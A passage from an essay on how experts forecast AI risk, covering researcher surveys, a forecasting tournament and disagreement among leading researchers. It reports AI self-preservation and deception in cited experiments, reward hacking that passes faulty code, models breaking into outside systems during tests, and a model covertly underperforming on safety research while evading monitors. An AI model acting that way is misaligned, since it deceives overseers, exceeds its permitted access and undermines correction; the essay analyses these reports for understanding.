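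Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider the danger real, and that at least one survey should ask them. She answered other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*: the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so people who dismissed extinction risk had little reason to decline, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5 percent, so higher participation by AI safety enthusiasts cannot account for that figure.

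Dietterich's objection about the assumption applies to only one of the four questions about catastrophe, the one on high-level machine intelligence. That question had the lowest mean, at 9 percent, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, because people often choose round numbers such as 5 percent for risks they have barely considered. In another study, which Grace discusses, college graduates gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace argues that researchers who meant a tiny probability would have written 0 or 1 percent instead of 5. That is plausible, but nobody has repeated the lightning experiment with AI researchers.

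Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey*, a smaller poll from the same month, asked 216 professors of computer science and engineering at 65 leading American programmes about AI's overall outcome. According to Grace and colleagues, 72 percent were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17 percent were pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68 percent in Grace's own survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. A journalist could use the professors' poll to report that experts are optimistic and Grace's to report that they fear extinction, even though the two groups' answers don't conflict.

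### Why leading researchers disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio fear that people will lose control of AI, while LeCun thinks engineers can build it to stay under control, a disagreement that ignorance of the technology cannot explain.

Hinton's main argument is a version of instrumental convergence. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a sufficiently intelligent AI will want to stay alive and gain more control. He doubted that people could keep such a system submissive, because it would be smart enough to get around their restrictions. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (*"Sock puppets"*, Forbes Australia, November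 2026).

Bengio is most concerned about AI agents that plan and act on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which such systems deceived people or tried to preserve themselves without being given that goal. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act, and could also help supervise agents. Bengio therefore sees loss of control as a consequence of how companies currently build AI, and thinks a different design could reduce the danger.

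Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, also spoke in Toronto. Forbes Australia quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards AI for scoring well rather than for helping people. For example, a model that is rewarded whenever its software passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to get faulty programs past the tests. If it becomes better at this than engineers are at noticing, its scores will keep rising while the engineers' control weakens.

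LeCun disputes the idea that AI will take over. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence because they understand too little of the physical world. He is also confident that engineers can control AI. Replying to Hinton on LinkedIn in August 2025, he proposed hardwiring AI so that it can only pursue objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails.

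Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, place less weight on the design of the AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a capable system is dangerous only if people give it power. Companies can limit what an AI has permission to do, monitor it and install fail-safes, as they do with other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work, which would give society time to find and fix problems.

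These researchers disagree largely about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes in time. LeCun's approach requires someone to specify the objectives and guardrails properly, and the leading AI systems of 2026 do not work the way he proposes. His doubts about language models have also looked weaker since AI began solving famous problems in mathematics, although those results don't show that it understands the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies restricting AI even when a less restricted system would make more money. Hinton and Christiano have to assume that future systems will get past human supervision, which experience with today's systems cannot prove. All of them know how neural networks work, but much of their disagreement is about future machines, competition between companies and the behaviour of governments, and research on neural networks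 doesn't give anyone special authority on the last two.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If expertise improves judgment about AI risk, experts should make better predictions than other careful people. The Forecasting Research Institute began to test this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate at predicting short-term events.

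According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 percent. Grace and colleagues report the participants' estimates for extinction caused by AI. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

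| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

AI experts gave a probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. This contradicts the idea that people who understand AI worry less about it, but it doesn't show that technical knowledge made the experts worry more. Experts on nuclear and biological threats gave nearly the same probability as AI experts, and the 15 people who specialised in existential risk gave the highest estimate. Selection could explain much of this pattern, since people who think the world is in danger are more likely to make a career of studying dangers.

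The participants had four months to persuade one another and incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. So unfamiliarity with the arguments is unlikely to be the main reason for the superforecasters' low estimates.

Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the shorter-term predictions whose outcomes were known, which covered 38 of the 172 questions. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

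| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The experts were therefore right about one large trend more than about four separate events. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would make the whole set about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but only if the results were independent.

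Across all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. On average, though, individual participants were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or continuing the existing trend. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they did not always underestimate technological progress.

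People who made accurate short-term forecasts did not hold systematically different views about long-term danger from those who made less accurate ones. The correlations were all close to zero, so these accuracy scores don't help readers decide whose forecasts about extinction to trust.

### Earlier dates and what happened by late 2026

AI researchers made one of their largest forecasting errors about mathematics. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by about 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that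 about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in Understanding AI (November 2026). He guided the approach, so this proof does not strictly meet the survey's condition, but it would have surprised most of the researchers just as much.

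A forecast of even odds by 2050 allows some chance of success by 2026, so one early result doesn't prove it wrong. Still, the researchers had put the task last, and AI completed it within three years.

Experts have also been too optimistic about the pace of AI progress, or at least have come to think so. For 15 of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave later dates in 2023. Their forecasts for human-level AI have moved in both directions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median date between 2040 and 2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013. Grace's surveys gave 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift between the last two came in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The surveys had different respondents and definitions, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

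People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions that 421 people had made about the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. On FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, their median forecast was 40 percent and the best AI scored 40.7 percent. They overestimated AI on a software repair test (forecasting 88 percent against an actual 80.9) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82). Their revenue forecast was much less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

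These forecasters were also unusually worried. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on benchmarks shows that worried people can judge AI's progress soberly, but it isn't evidence that their worry is justified, because a calmer group might have forecast the same scores.

LEAP's members may again be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours. In the same survey, the median expert thought that artificial general intelligence, if it arrives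 this century, will arrive around 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects such AI far sooner than LEAP's experts do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. LEAP's experts had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists and is affordable, which may explain part of the gap of more than twenty years between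 the forecasts, but surely not all of it.

### Why accuracy about speed does not prove accuracy about control

Forecasters of AI's abilities get regular feedback because test scores for new models appear within days, but forecasters of extinction get almost none. Suppose the tournament's probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2022. The median superforecaster's 0.38 percent would imply a 99.98 percent chance of surviving the first four years, and the median AI expert's 3 percent would imply 99.84 percent. Humanity's survival to 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of which group was right.

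Predicting how fast AI will advance is also different from predicting whether people can control it. An engineer with the necessary knowledge of computing power, data and recent trends might correctly predict that AI will do most programming by 2027 but be wrong about whether it will follow instructions when nobody is watching. The second prediction depends on what goals training produces, how well supervisors can detect deception, and whether companies act on warnings.

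Faster progress can still be a reason to raise an estimate of risk. LEAP's figures for 2100 put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress. If someone accepts these figures, ignores scenarios in between, and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. If she raises that chance to 60 percent because of the events of 2026, her estimate rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 percent. But the 10 and 2 percent figures are themselves judgments about control, and the benchmark results have not tested them.

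Reports from AI developers provide more direct evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

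LeCun or Narayanan could reasonably regard this as an ordinary engineering failure, because people made an error in the setup and better restrictions could prevent a repeat. Hinton could answer that the engineers wrongly believed they had contained the models, and that the models did not stop when the evidence suggested they should. The incidents show that developers lack complete control even during their own tests, but not that a model would resist being switched off.

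*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, raises more doubt about whether engineers can find and repair faults. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on matched programming tasks. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research to make AI more capable, but about 10 percent when OpenAI presented it as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and thought an open refusal would often have been right.

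OpenAI's staff noticed and measured the problem, which supports some confidence in engineers. But the systems meant to monitor the model mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause. Engineers have less reason to trust that testing will reveal faults and retraining will remove them when a model can hide poor work from its monitors and nobody knows which part of its training to change.
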